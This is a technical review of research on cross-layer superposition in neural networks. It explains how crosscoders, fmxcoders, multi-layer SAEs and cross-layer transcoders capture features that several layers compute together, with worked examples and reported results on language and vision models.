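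Adler and Shavit's limit of $\sqrt{n \log n}$ for computing $n$ new features is higher, but it doesn't apply here because the task is fixed and the count leaves out the weights that average the neurons for each pair.

Trained networks may not work this way. Hänni and colleagues chose the weights by hand, and Shi and colleagues found no proof that training would arrive at such a solution. *Compressed Computation* (2025) points out that such constructions generally rely on sparse weights, meaning that most inputs have no effect on a given neuron.

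Being able to read the ANDs from a layer is also weak evidence that the network uses them, because Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes them readable too.

### Scattering the neurons over many layers

Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers working on this theory, proposed a way to turn the universal AND into cross-layer superposition. His construction uses a network of 20 MLP layers without attention. It reserves some dimensions of the residual stream for the input features and others for the ANDs, and assigns each of the 10,000 neurons to a random layer, about 500 per layer. Every neuron still reads only from the input dimensions and writes only to the AND dimensions.

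No layer changes anything that another layer reads, so each neuron receives the same input as it did in the single layer. After the last layer, the sum of all the outputs is also the same.

Each layer has about 5 of the 100 neurons that read both A and B. When A and B are both true, each layer adds about 0.05 in the direction for "A and B", so the total is about 0.5 after ten layers and 1 after twenty.

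A single layer's contribution to the feature is inaccurate as well as weak, because it depends on only about 5 neurons. By chance, 3 of those 5 will also read some third feature C. When A and C are true and B is false, that layer's contribution is 60 percent of what it would be for A and B. About 8 of the 998 other features should cause an error at least this large. Over all 100 neurons, it is very unlikely that any of the 998 reaches even 30 percent. The accuracy comes from averaging over the layers, so an SAE trained on the residual stream partway through would be trained on a mixture of partly computed values.

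The construction proves that cross-layer superposition is possible, but not that trained networks use it. Spreading a feature across layers also delays any later computation that uses the finished feature, because the last of these layers must run first. Completing the feature early therefore helps when further steps depend on it. This makes it more plausible that a trained network would divide a feature among a few neighboring layers than among all of them.

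### From single features to whole circuits

ANDs are very simple computations. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extended the idea to whole neural networks. They take $T$ small networks, each with $n$ parameters, and ask how large a single network must be to contain all of them if only $k$ are in use on any one input. Up to logarithmic factors, they find that it needs

$$N \approx kTn$$

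parameters. Suppose each small network has a residual stream of $d$ dimensions and MLP layers of $m$ neurons, and the large one has $D$ dimensions and $M$ neurons per layer. The large network then has room for about

$$T \approx \frac{MD}{k\,m\,d}$$

small ones. If each small network had its own neurons, there would be room for only $M/m$.

The method resembles the one for ANDs. Each small network gets a random subspace of the large network's residual stream, and a group of neurons in the large network represents each of the small network's neurons. Averaging over the group recovers the original neuron's value. The subspaces overlap slightly and the groups share neurons, which creates noise.

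The original calculation underestimated how this noise grows over several layers. Active circuits leak small signals into inactive ones. The weights of the inactive circuits are still there, so they process these signals and can pass them back as noise in the next layer. In a corrected version, inactive circuits sit far enough below the ReLU's threshold that small signals don't activate them. This blocks most of the noise. To keep even the worst errors small, the number of circuits can be at most about

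$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{k^2 d^2},$$

where $d$ and $D$ are now the numbers of neurons per layer in a small circuit and in the large network.

For circuits with $d = 10$, a network with $D = 10{,}000$ and $k = 4$ active circuits, the estimates are as follows, without constants and logarithms:

| | Formula | Number of circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons for each circuit | $D/d$ | 1,000 |
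| Shared neurons, original estimate | $D^2/(k d^2)$ | 250,000 |
| Shared neurons, corrected for the worst errors | $D^2/(k^2 d^2)$ | 62,500 |
| Storing the circuits' values without computing | $\tfrac1d\, e^{D/(8kd)}$ | 4 trillion |

In practice, the benefit of sharing depends on the constants. *Rotations in Superposition* describes a test with hand-coded weights, in which each circuit rotates a two-dimensional input. The corrected method worked as long as $T(d/D)^2$ stayed below about 0.004. With that constant, the network in the table can hold 4,000 circuits, only four times as many as without sharing. If $D$ is less than 250 times $d$, sharing doesn't add any circuits. The test networks were small enough to run on a laptop, which left little room for superposition.

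These constructions are multi-step circuits in superposition, because each layer of a small circuit occupies one layer of the large network. A deeper network could also spread the neurons for each step over a group of consecutive layers, provided that no layer in the group reads what the others write. A single circuit could therefore have several steps, each computed jointly by several layers.

It isn't known how many features a network can compute in this way. Shi and colleagues searched the literature and found no published limit on how many features can be spread across layers. They say that adding up the widths of the layers wouldn't give one, because the layers depend on each other. Stating a limit would also require specifying whether the features must be readable from the activations of several layers together, or only from the residual stream that one layer passes to the next.

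Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, argues that any account in which each feature is represented within a single layer would have to explain why a network's shape matters so little. Earlier research on scaling found that two transformers with the same number of parameters perform about equally well even if one is twice as wide and has a quarter of the layers. But the wider one has only half as many neurons in total, so if both learn the same features, it has to represent twice as many features per neuron. That would require sparser features, but sparsity depends on the data, which are the same for both models.

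Katta notes that cross-layer superposition solves this problem only if the number of features grows faster than the number of neurons. The argument assumes that both models are packed as tightly as possible, so if the narrower model has spare capacity, the two can learn the same features without contradiction. The capacity formulas above also depend on the number of parameters rather than neurons, and both models have the same number of parameters.

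### What an exact match and a tolerant match each leave out

If a network computes a feature in the scattered way, a per-layer transcoder has difficulty whether its match is exact or approximate.

In the network with 20 layers, each layer has 500 neurons, so a transcoder with 500 latents can copy a layer's neurons with no error. It is also sparse, because when A and B are the only true features, only the 5 latents that read both are active. This transcoder is excellent by the usual measures, but each latent means "at least two of these 100 or so features are true", and none means "A and B".

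The replacement model does produce the right sum. But a researcher who traces the finished feature backward will find about 100 latents spread over 20 layers, each contributing 1 percent. Attribution graphs usually keep only the strongest connections, so pruning could easily remove most of these latents.

A transcoder with some error may lose the feature altogether. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that ten layers each contribute a tenth of a feature that has direction $u$, a vector of length 1. When the feature is present, the output of layer $\ell$ is

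$$y_\ell = r_\ell + 0.1\,u,$$

where $r_\ell$ is everything else the layer writes, has length 1 and is perpendicular to $u$. The feature accounts for $0.01/1.01$, or about 1 percent, of the squared length of each output. A transcoder that reproduces $r_\ell$ and ignores $u$ therefore looks very good. But the ten missing pieces add up to $u$, which has length 1, as much as everything else a whole layer writes.

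The ten errors, each of length 0.1, all point the same way because they belong to the same feature, so their sum has length 1. If they were perpendicular to each other, their sum would be only about 0.32 long.

The sparsity penalty makes this kind of loss likely. An L1 penalty lowers the activation of a latent with decoder vector $u$ by $\lambda/2$, or to zero if the activation would be smaller than that. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the result depends on how the network divides the feature:

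| | Strength in each layer | Latent's activation |
|---|---|---|
| One layer writes the whole feature | 1 | 0.9 |
| Ten layers write a tenth each | 0.1 | 0 |

In the second case, the penalty removes the feature from all ten transcoders. A penalty on the number of active latents has a similar effect. Adding a latent lowers the squared error by 1 in the first case and by 0.01 in the second, so a penalty 100 times smaller is enough to remove the feature in the second case.

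### Tighter tolerances and wider dictionaries

Matching each layer closely enough to capture such a feature is difficult because most features are rare. If the feature in the illustration is present on one token in 1,000, leaving it out raises each layer's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by only about 0.00001. The lowest FVU that *DifFRACT* reported for any layer of its image model was 0.001, a hundred times larger. In general, if $n$ layers share a feature equally, the variance each one contributes falls as $1/n^2$. Even if researchers could match each layer that closely, they might only get the exact match described above, with its 100 fragments.

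They could also measure the error of all ten layers together. If the ten vectors $r_\ell$ are perpendicular to each other, $u$ makes up 1/11 of the squared length of the summed output, or about 9 percent, so its absence is easier to notice. But training the transcoders together to reduce this error might not make each one write the same share of the feature as the layer it replaces. If the penalty counts active latents, it is lower when one transcoder writes the whole feature with one latent than when ten each write a tenth. The transcoders would then produce the right sum without matching the individual layers.

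Wider dictionaries are more promising. A transcoder reads the layer's input, which contains enough information to tell whether A and B are both true. A wide transcoder could have a latent that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ and writes the combined output of the layer's 5 neurons for that pair. When only A and B are true, this gives the right output with one active latent instead of five. Per-layer transcoders could therefore still detect a feature in cross-layer superposition. A researcher might find a latent for "A and B" in each of the 20 layers and recognize that these latents belong together.

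This would require a dictionary of up to 499,500 latents in every layer, though, or about 10 million in total. Training would produce a latent only for pairs that occur often enough to justify the penalty.

The latents would also misdescribe how the layer works. If A, B and C are all true, a neuron that reads all three has value 2. In the transcoder, the latents for the three pairs each add one copy of that neuron's output, for a total of 3. They resemble the memorizing latent in Olah's toy model, which gave the right output on a common input but differed from the layer on other inputs.

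Matching latents across 20 transcoders is another problem. Lindsey and colleagues say researchers could in theory group latents from separate SAEs by how similar their activations are, but that this may be difficult because training is partly random. The same probably applies to TopK transcoders, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found that few TopK transcoder latents recur in a second training run, except those that copy neurons.

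### Reading the sum in the residual stream

Templeton and colleagues partly avoided the problem by training their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Cross-layer superposition was one of their reasons for this choice. The stream at that point contains the sum of what the earlier layers contribute to a feature, so an SAE may find the feature even if no single layer contains it. In the ten-layer illustration, the SAE's input would include $u$ at its full length of 1.

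This works only for features that are complete at the chosen point. In the middle of the 20-layer network, "A and B" has half its final strength and is easier to confuse with other pairs. Templeton and colleagues call the problem "very fundamental" and expect that features that later layers help represent will remain impossible to interpret properly. An SAE at a later layer would capture more of these features in complete form, but it would still miss any that the remaining layers complete.

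SAEs also don't explain the computation itself. Templeton and colleagues would ideally use transcoders to study it, but they say transcoders are especially hard to reconcile with cross-layer superposition.

Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can recover part of the explanation by taking the dot product of an SAE latent's encoder vector with each earlier layer's output. This gives each layer's contribution to the latent's value before its ReLU. In the illustration, the ten contributions would be equal. But they would also be equal if one layer had written a tenth of the feature and each of the next nine had read it and added another tenth.

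## What dictionaries shared between layers find in trained models

If several layers compute a feature together, a dictionary trained on only one of them gets incomplete information about it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a single dictionary, which they call a crosscoder, on the activations of many layers. Each latent has one activation per token but a separate direction in every layer.

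### How a crosscoder works

Let $a^\ell$ be a token's activation vector at layer $\ell$. The crosscoder has an encoder matrix and a decoder matrix for each layer and computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,a^\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^\ell = W^\ell_{\text{dec}}\,z + b^\ell_{\text{dec}}.$$

The sum inside the ReLU lets a latent combine weak evidence from many layers. In the 20-layer network that computes "A and B", each layer's output gives an unreliable value of about 0.05 when both features are true. A crosscoder trained on those outputs could add all 20 values, which would make the readout as accurate as if all 100 neurons were in one layer.

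Training minimizes

$$\sum_\ell \|a^\ell - \hat a^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|,$$

where $d_i^\ell$ is latent $i$'s decoder vector at layer $\ell$. The penalty multiplies each activation by the sum of the lengths of the latent's decoder vectors. An alternative is to join these vectors into one long vector and use its length, $\sqrt{\sum_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|^2}$.

Suppose a latent has activation 1 and writes a vector of length 1 in each of four layers. Before multiplying by $\lambda$, its penalty is 4 with the sum of the lengths and 2 with the joint length. The penalties of four separate SAEs that each used one such latent would also total 4. The sum therefore makes a crosscoder's loss comparable to that of separate SAEs, while the joint length would give the crosscoder a lower penalty for latents spread over layers.

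The sum also allows latents to be specific to a few layers. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 in one layer, adding a vector of length 0.1 in another layer raises the sum by 0.1 but the joint length by only 0.005, so penalizing the joint length barely discourages small additions in every layer. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, describes this effect in crosscoders that compare two models instead of several layers. Some latents belong to only one model when the sum is used, but none do with the joint length.

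However, the sum does not help preserve features that many layers each write weakly. In the earlier illustration, ten layers each wrote a tenth of a feature, and a penalty with $\lambda = 0.2$ removed it from all ten transcoders. A crosscoder trained on the same ten outputs would also lose it, because the penalty still lowers the strength in each layer by $\lambda/2 = 0.1$. With the joint length, the feature would keep about two-thirds of its strength. Training on the residual stream also avoids most of the problem, because the feature's strength there grows from 0.1 to 1 across the ten layers, and the penalty removes it completely only at the first.

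### Which layers a latent can use

Crosscoders differ in which layers each latent may read and which it has to rebuild:

| Variant | A latent reads | A latent helps to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | all layers | the activations of the same layers |
| Weakly causal | one layer | the activations of that layer and later ones |
| Strictly causal | one layer | only activations that the network computes afterward |

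A latent in an acausal crosscoder can use information from a late layer to reconstruct an early one. It can therefore describe what is present across the network, but it can't represent a step in the computation, because the network computes earlier layers before later ones. The cross-layer transcoder, which predicts MLP outputs, is a strictly causal crosscoder.

Lindsey and colleagues found that weakly causal crosscoders needed roughly three to four times as many latents as acausal ones for the same performance. One likely reason is that a weakly causal latent has to get its activation from a single layer. If later layers add relevant evidence, other latents have to represent the resulting change.

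Crosscoders also take a lot of compute. McDougall and colleagues point out that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers when latents write to all later layers. For Gemma 3, they trained weakly causal crosscoders on only four layers of each model, at 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of its depth.

### Eighteen layers, one dictionary

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They rescaled each layer's activations so that all layers counted about equally, used the same $\lambda$ for both methods, and chose the best dictionary size and training length for each of several compute budgets.

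With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the SAEs. *Crosscoder*, a set of informal notes on this research, estimates that the advantage was equivalent to having about 8 times as many latents. But each crosscoder latent needs an encoder and a decoder vector for all 18 layers, so training a crosscoder with 10,000 latents takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each, or 180,000 in total. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

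The crosscoder had a clearer advantage in the number of latents needed to describe a token across the whole model. For the SAEs, this number is the sum of L0 over all 18 dictionaries. A feature that stays in the residual stream throughout counts 18 times in that sum but only once in the crosscoder's L0. *Crosscoder* reports an L0 15 to 40 times lower than the SAEs' total. Merging identical latents could explain a factor of 18 at most, so the upper end of this range must have an additional cause, perhaps the different sizes of the dictionaries.

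These gains show that the activations of different layers have much in common, as one would expect if many features persist across layers. McDougall and colleagues found the same redundancy when they tried to initialize a multi-layer dictionary with single-layer latents. Many latents from different layers represented nearly the same concept, so the team had to exclude those that closely matched ones already chosen.

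Persistence alone would favor the crosscoder, so neither result requires any feature to be in cross-layer superposition.

### Gradual growth and changing directions

The length of a latent's decoder vector in each layer shows how strongly the latent is present there. Lindsey and colleagues plotted these lengths for 50 randomly chosen latents. Most latents peaked in one layer and were weaker before and after it. Some appeared or disappeared suddenly, but the change was often gradual, and many had decoder vectors of substantial length in most or all layers.

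They also looked for the number of layers a feature typically spans by limiting each latent to a window of consecutive layers. As they widened the window from one layer to all 18, the loss improved at a fairly steady rate. If most features had spanned, say, four layers, widening the window beyond four should have helped much less.

Cross-layer superposition would produce gradual growth in the residual stream, but amplification could produce the same decoder lengths. Lindsey and colleagues therefore call their result only "consistent with" cross-layer superposition and suggest analyzing the circuits behind such latents to determine which explanation is right. Shi and colleagues interpret the evidence the same way.

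The decoder vectors also changed direction from layer to layer. Their directions were much more similar across layers than chance would predict, but most drifted substantially, even where the latent remained strong. One latent persisted throughout the model while its direction changed rapidly.

The residual connection alone can't cause this drift, because it passes every vector on unchanged. For example, a latent's direction can change from (1, 0) in one layer to (1, 1) in the next only if something adds (0, 1) when the latent is active. Lindsey and colleagues therefore conclude that the network does more than pass these features along.

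The layers could still be adding a copy of the feature in a new direction. To study this, Lindsey and colleagues trained a different crosscoder on a single MLP layer. It computed its latents from the layer's input alone and used them to reconstruct both the input and the output. The latents fell into three clear groups: those present only in the input, only in the output, and in both. Latents in the last group often had quite different directions in the input and the output, which suggests that MLP layers pass on many features in new directions without transforming them nonlinearly.

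The latents present only in the output are better candidates for newly computed features. One was active on words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were latents for individual words of this kind. The layer seems to combine these specific cases into a more general concept. This computation is within one layer, so it doesn't show whether other layers contribute to the same concept.

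Drift can also result from how a crosscoder groups features. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a crosscoder treats two features as the same if they are active on the same data, whatever their directions. If a later layer computes a new feature that is active on the same tokens as an earlier one, one latent can cover both, and its direction would then change across layers because of the new feature.

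### How many layers a latent depends on

A latent's decoder vectors show which layers it writes to, but not which layers determine its activation. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues measured the two separately. For the decoder, they divide the sum of a latent's decoder lengths by the largest one and call the result norm coherence:

$$c^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_\ell \|d^\ell\|}{\max_\ell \|d^\ell\|}.$$

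It is 1 if the latent writes to a single layer and equals the number of layers if the latent writes equally to all of them.

For the encoder, they set one layer's activations to zero, leave the other layers as they are, and measure the relative change in the latent's activation, averaged over tokens. If $S_\ell$ is this change for layer $\ell$, the functional coherence is

$$c^{\text{func}} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_\ell}{\max_\ell S_\ell}.$$

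Suppose a latent without a bias gets 3 from one layer and 0.1 from each of seven others, for an activation of 3.7. Removing the first layer lowers the activation by 81 percent, and removing any one of the others lowers it by about 3 percent. The functional coherence is $1/0.81$, or about 1.2, so the latent depends mostly on one layer. If all eight layers contributed equally, the functional coherence would be 8.

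Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on the residual stream at eight middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents, with an average of 64 active per token. In Pythia-410M, a standard crosscoder had an average norm coherence above 7 but an average functional coherence of only about 2. Most latents wrote to nearly all the layers but took their activation mainly from one or two.

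This casts doubt on the idea that crosscoders find features by combining weak evidence from many layers, but it doesn't show that the features belong to only one or two layers. If a feature persists with equal strength in all eight layers, a latent can detect it in one layer but must still reconstruct it in all eight. The latent's norm coherence is then correctly measured as 8 and its functional coherence as 1.

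The same can happen with a feature in cross-layer superposition. After the last contributing layer, the residual stream contains the whole feature, so a latent can get its activation from there. Functional coherence therefore can't show whether one layer or several computed the feature.

### Making latents depend on more layers

Demou and colleagues treat the low functional coherence as a defect of standard crosscoders and make two changes to correct it. They call the result an fmxcoder, short for factorized masked crosscoder.

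The first change links a latent's weights in different layers, which a standard crosscoder learns independently. In the simpler of two versions, the encoder weight for coordinate $j$, latent $i$ and layer $\ell$ is

$$E_{ji\ell} = \sum_r W_{jr}\,U_{ir}\,V_{\ell r}.$$

Each term combines a direction in the activation space, an amount for each latent and a pattern over the layers. All latents share the same set of directions and patterns. The main results use a tensor ring, which multiplies three matrices instead of three numbers, so the same layer pattern can act differently on different latents. It has as many parameters as the standard crosscoder.

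The second change sets each layer's input to zero with 5 percent probability during training, while still requiring the crosscoder to rebuild every layer. With eight layers, about a third of tokens lose at least one layer's input. A latent that depends on a single layer fails whenever that layer is missing, so training favors latents that can also use other layers.

Demou and colleagues tested the latents on six classification tasks, such as identifying the language of a text or the topic of a news story. For each task, they chose the single latent that best separated the classes. The table gives average F1 scores, which count both missed cases and false alarms, with 100 as a perfect score:

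| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder without masking | fmxcoder with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The fmxcoders also had 25 to 50 percent less squared error than standard crosscoders. In Gemma 2 2B, though, their error without masking was 2.03, higher than the separate SAEs' 1.58.

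The best classification scores came from fmxcoders without masking, whose functional coherence was still about 2. Masking roughly doubled the coherence but lowered the scores by 4 to 9 points. The improvement in classification therefore comes from linking the weights, not from latents that depend on more layers.

Other evidence does favor such latents. In a masked fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B, latents with high functional coherence responded to US states and cities (6.9), words for negative feelings (7.0) and verbs of advocacy (7.1). Latents with a coherence of 1.0 responded to digits, closing brackets and fragments of words. GPT-4o-mini also judged latents by the tokens that activated them most strongly. It found a clear shared meaning for 3,319 latents in this fmxcoder and 405 in the standard crosscoder. For GPT-2 small, the counts were 2,045 and 160.

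These counts cover only masked fmxcoders and standard crosscoders, so they don't separate the effect of masking from that of linking the weights. Demou and colleagues warn that GPT-4o-mini is not always reliable at this judgment. They also trained each dictionary only once.

Masking also favors features that persist across layers, because a latent can survive the loss of a layer only if other layers contain the same information. High functional coherence in a masked fmxcoder is therefore partly a product of training with masking, and it is not evidence that several layers computed the feature.

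### One direction for all layers

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained an ordinary SAE on residual stream vectors from every layer, treating each vector as a separate example. Each latent in a multi-layer SAE has the same direction in all layers but a separate activation in each, whereas a crosscoder latent has a single activation and a separate direction in each layer.

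Because the residual stream carries vectors forward, Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones. To test this, they measured the variance of the layers in which a latent is active, weighting each layer by the latent's activation there. If a latent is active only in layer 2 on one token and only in layer 6 on another, the variance is 0 for each token but 4 for the two together. If it were equally active in both layers on both tokens, the variance would be 4 for each token and for the two together.

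The Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, behaved much more like the first case. Over 10 million tokens, the average variance for a single latent was 54 to 88 percent of the total variance over all latents, so most latents were active in many layers. But a latent's variance on a single token was only about 1 to 10 percent of its overall variance, so it was typically active in only a few layers at a time, and these layers changed from token to token.

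The drift that Lindsey and colleagues found can reconcile this result with the many crosscoder latents that span most of the network. When a feature's direction changes across layers, a crosscoder can represent it with a single latent, but a multi-layer SAE has to use different latents. Lawson and colleagues also describe drift as a significant obstacle to finding meaningful variables with SAEs.

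Competition between latents may contribute. The multi-layer SAEs in these measurements kept only the 32 largest latents in each layer. If other features grow stronger, the latent for a persistent feature can drop out of the top 32 while the feature remains in the residual stream.

Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for drift with the tuned lens, a set of linear maps that bring each layer's activations closer to the form they take in the last layer. This made latents somewhat more persistent on single prompts, but most of the pattern remained. If all features had changed direction together, one map per layer could have undone the change. The limited improvement suggests that different features drift in different ways, although the maps were trained to help predict the next token, not to align features.

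They had first tried joining the activations of all layers into one vector, as a crosscoder does, and they acknowledge that this might suit cross-layer superposition better. They abandoned it because a single activation for the whole network doesn't show how information changes from layer to layer. Attention also brings in new context at each layer, so the early and late activations at one position may have little in common.

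### How common joint computation might be

These experiments provide good evidence that many features persist across layers, and that layers often change the direction or strength of existing features. None of the experiments counts features that several layers compute together. Such joint computation could account for some of the gradual growth that Lindsey and colleagues observed, but the experiments don't measure how much.

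The number of latents that span many layers isn't a reliable estimate of the number of features that span many layers. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that a latent shared by two models has twice the penalty of a latent in only one, but also reduces the error twice as much. When there are too few latents for all the features, training therefore favors shared features. The loss has the same form for layers, so a small crosscoder should overrepresent features that span many of them. But the penalty can also make a latent omit layers where its feature contributes weakly, so the feature appears to span fewer layers than it does.

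Shi and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis by Tang and colleagues, which found that the training objectives of SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders don't always determine a unique set of latents. Two crosscoders could therefore reconstruct the activations equally well but differ in which features they represent as spanning layers.

To distinguish joint computation from amplification, researchers need to connect a crosscoder's latents to the neurons that produce them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) suggests this will be difficult. It describes a crosscoder trained at 17 points in a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. At a typical MLP neuron, the most influential latent accounted for only 30 percent of the summed absolute influence of all latents. In a middle layer, keeping only the most influential latent at each neuron preserved about 10 percent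 of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered.

Adding a penalty on the influence of all other latents raised this to 63 percent, so part of the difficulty comes from how researchers train crosscoders. The dictionary was also small, with 1,536 latents for a residual stream of 768 dimensions. But a simpler account of each neuron's inputs wouldn't replace an experiment that removes an earlier layer's contribution.

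## How cross-layer transcoders work and how well they match

A crosscoder describes activations the network has already computed, so it can't replace any layer. Ameisen and colleagues used shared latents like a crosscoder's to predict the outputs of MLP layers, as a transcoder does. In their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single latent can therefore represent a feature that several layers produce together.

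### One encoder per layer and many decoders

Let $x^\ell$ be the input of MLP layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ its output, with layers numbered from 1 to $L$. The CLT has one encoder matrix for each layer:

$$z^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell).$$

A separate decoder matrix connects each layer to itself and to every later layer. The CLT's prediction for layer $\ell$ adds up what all the latents at that layer and earlier ones write to it:

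$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,z^k.$$

In a cross-layer transcoder, one decoder matrix writes to the first layer, two write to the second, and so on, for a total of $L(L+1)/2$ across $L$ layers. A network with three MLP layers needs 6 decoder matrices, and one with 36 needs 666. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) need only one per layer.

Training minimizes

$$\sum_{\ell} \|y^\ell - \hat y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|D_i^\ell\|\,z_i^\ell\big),$$

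where $\|D_i^\ell\|$ is the joint length of all of a latent's decoder vectors, as in the second crosscoder penalty. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, and the constant $c$ sets how quickly it does so. Any latent with a strong enough output therefore has a penalty of about 1, so the penalty roughly counts active latents and hardly weakens the strong ones.

The sparsity penalty also hardly discourages a latent from writing to more layers. Suppose $c = 4$ and a latent with activation 1 writes a vector of length 1 to one layer. Its penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$, is $\tanh(4)$, or 0.9993. Writing a second vector of length 1 to another layer increases the joint length to 1.41, but the penalty can rise by at most 0.0007 because $\tanh$ never exceeds 1.

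### A feature that three layers build together

Suppose three MLP layers jointly compute the feature "A and B". The residual stream contains $a$ and $b$ from the start, each equal to 1 if its property is present and 0 otherwise. When A and B are both present, each layer adds $u/3$ to it, where $u$ is a unit vector.

A CLT can represent this with one latent in the first layer. Its encoder computes $(a+b)/2$, which is 0, ½ or 1, and a threshold of 0.75 removes everything except the last case. Its three decoder vectors are all $u/3$, so the CLT predicts every layer's output exactly. PLTs can match the outputs too, but they need a latent in each layer:

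| | Three PLTs | One CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 3, one in each layer | 1, in the first layer |
| Each latent writes | $u/3$ to its own layer | $u/3$ to each of the three layers |
| Total penalty with $c = 4$ | $3\tanh(1.33) = 2.61$ | $\tanh(2.31) = 0.98$ |

The CLT also simplifies the connections to later latents. The direct contribution of latent $i$ in layer $k$ to latent $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the same token position is

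$$z_i \Big(\sum_{m=k}^{\ell-1} d_i^{\,k\to m}\Big)\cdot e_j,$$

where $d_i^{\,k\to m}$ is the decoder vector for layer $m$ and $e_j$ is the later latent's encoder vector. If $u \cdot e_j = 1$, a latent in the fourth layer receives a contribution of 1 through a single connection. With PLTs it would receive a third through each of three connections, and a researcher would have to notice that they belong together.

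A CLT is also less likely than a PLT to lose a weakly written feature. In the earlier illustration, where ten layers each wrote a tenth of a feature, a latent in one PLT lowered the squared error by 0.01. One CLT latent can lower the error by 0.01 in each of the ten layers, or 0.1 in total, so the CLT can keep the feature under a penalty up to ten times as large. If one layer wrote the whole feature, a latent for it would lower the error by 1, so a CLT is still more likely to lose a feature spread over layers than one written by a single layer.

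The example works because all three layers read the same information. If attention adds relevant information between two layers, a latent that reads before that point can't use it, so the CLT needs more latents.

The same latent would also fit amplification, in which only the first layer responds to A and B and the next two each add another third to the growing feature. The input to the first layer and the outputs of all three are the same as before, so the training loss is the same in both cases. Under amplification, the CLT skips two steps that the network takes.

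### Error and agreement in two language models

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The research model has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT has 17 encoders and 153 decoder matrices. The largest CLTs gave these results:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in total | 10 million | 30 million |
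| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| L0 over all layers | 88 | 235 |
| Normalized reconstruction error | about 11.5 percent | 21.7 percent |

An L0 of 88 over 17 layers averages only about five active latents per layer. Haiku's CLT had almost twice the error, even though it had more latents and more of them were active at a time. In both models, larger dictionaries had lower errors.

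The largest CLT for the 18-layer model is the replacement described earlier, which matched the original's top token on 50 percent of prompts chosen to exclude easy predictions. The prompts were random short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, with its books left out.

Barez and colleagues caution that the test used short text similar to the training data, and that it provides little evidence about larger models or unfamiliar inputs. They add that other measures, such as KL divergence, might give different results.

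### Comparison with per-layer transcoders

CLTs agreed with the original model's top token more often than PLTs with the same total number of latents. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the attribution graphs that the two methods produce, using 10 million latents for each:

| | CLT | PLTs | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length from input to output | 2.3 | 3.7 | An analogy about capital cities |
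| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 | "Examiner interviews are available via" |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 | "Examiner interviews are available via" |

These figures come from graphs for single prompts, and the path length is an average over the paths in one graph. Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the scores over a set of test prompts, and they report that switching from PLTs to a CLT improved these averages more than any other change they made. The direction of the difference is well supported, but its size on these two prompts may not be typical.

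The CLT has a much higher replacement score than the PLTs, although their completeness scores are nearly equal. As in the earlier chain example, the replacement score should be roughly the completeness score raised to the power of the path length, which gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for the PLTs. Both are close to the actual scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt. The CLT's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from shorter paths, with little improvement at each step. Shorter paths raise the replacement score whether or not the original network takes the steps that the CLT leaves out.

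With equal numbers of latents, a CLT for 17 MLP layers has five times as many parameters as the PLTs combined. Ameisen and colleagues found that with equal training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others.

In image recognition, the advantage mostly disappears. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* compares the two methods on a 12-layer version of CLIP, which divides an image into patches and gives each patch a token. One additional token collects information from the whole image, and CLIP classifies the image from it. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories:

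| What the transcoders replaced | Original | PLTs | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 MLP layers, summary token only | 80.4 | 80.5 | 80.9 |
| Last 5, all tokens | 80.4 | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| Last 9, all tokens | 80.4 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| All 12, all tokens | 80.4 | 70.1 | 68.9 |

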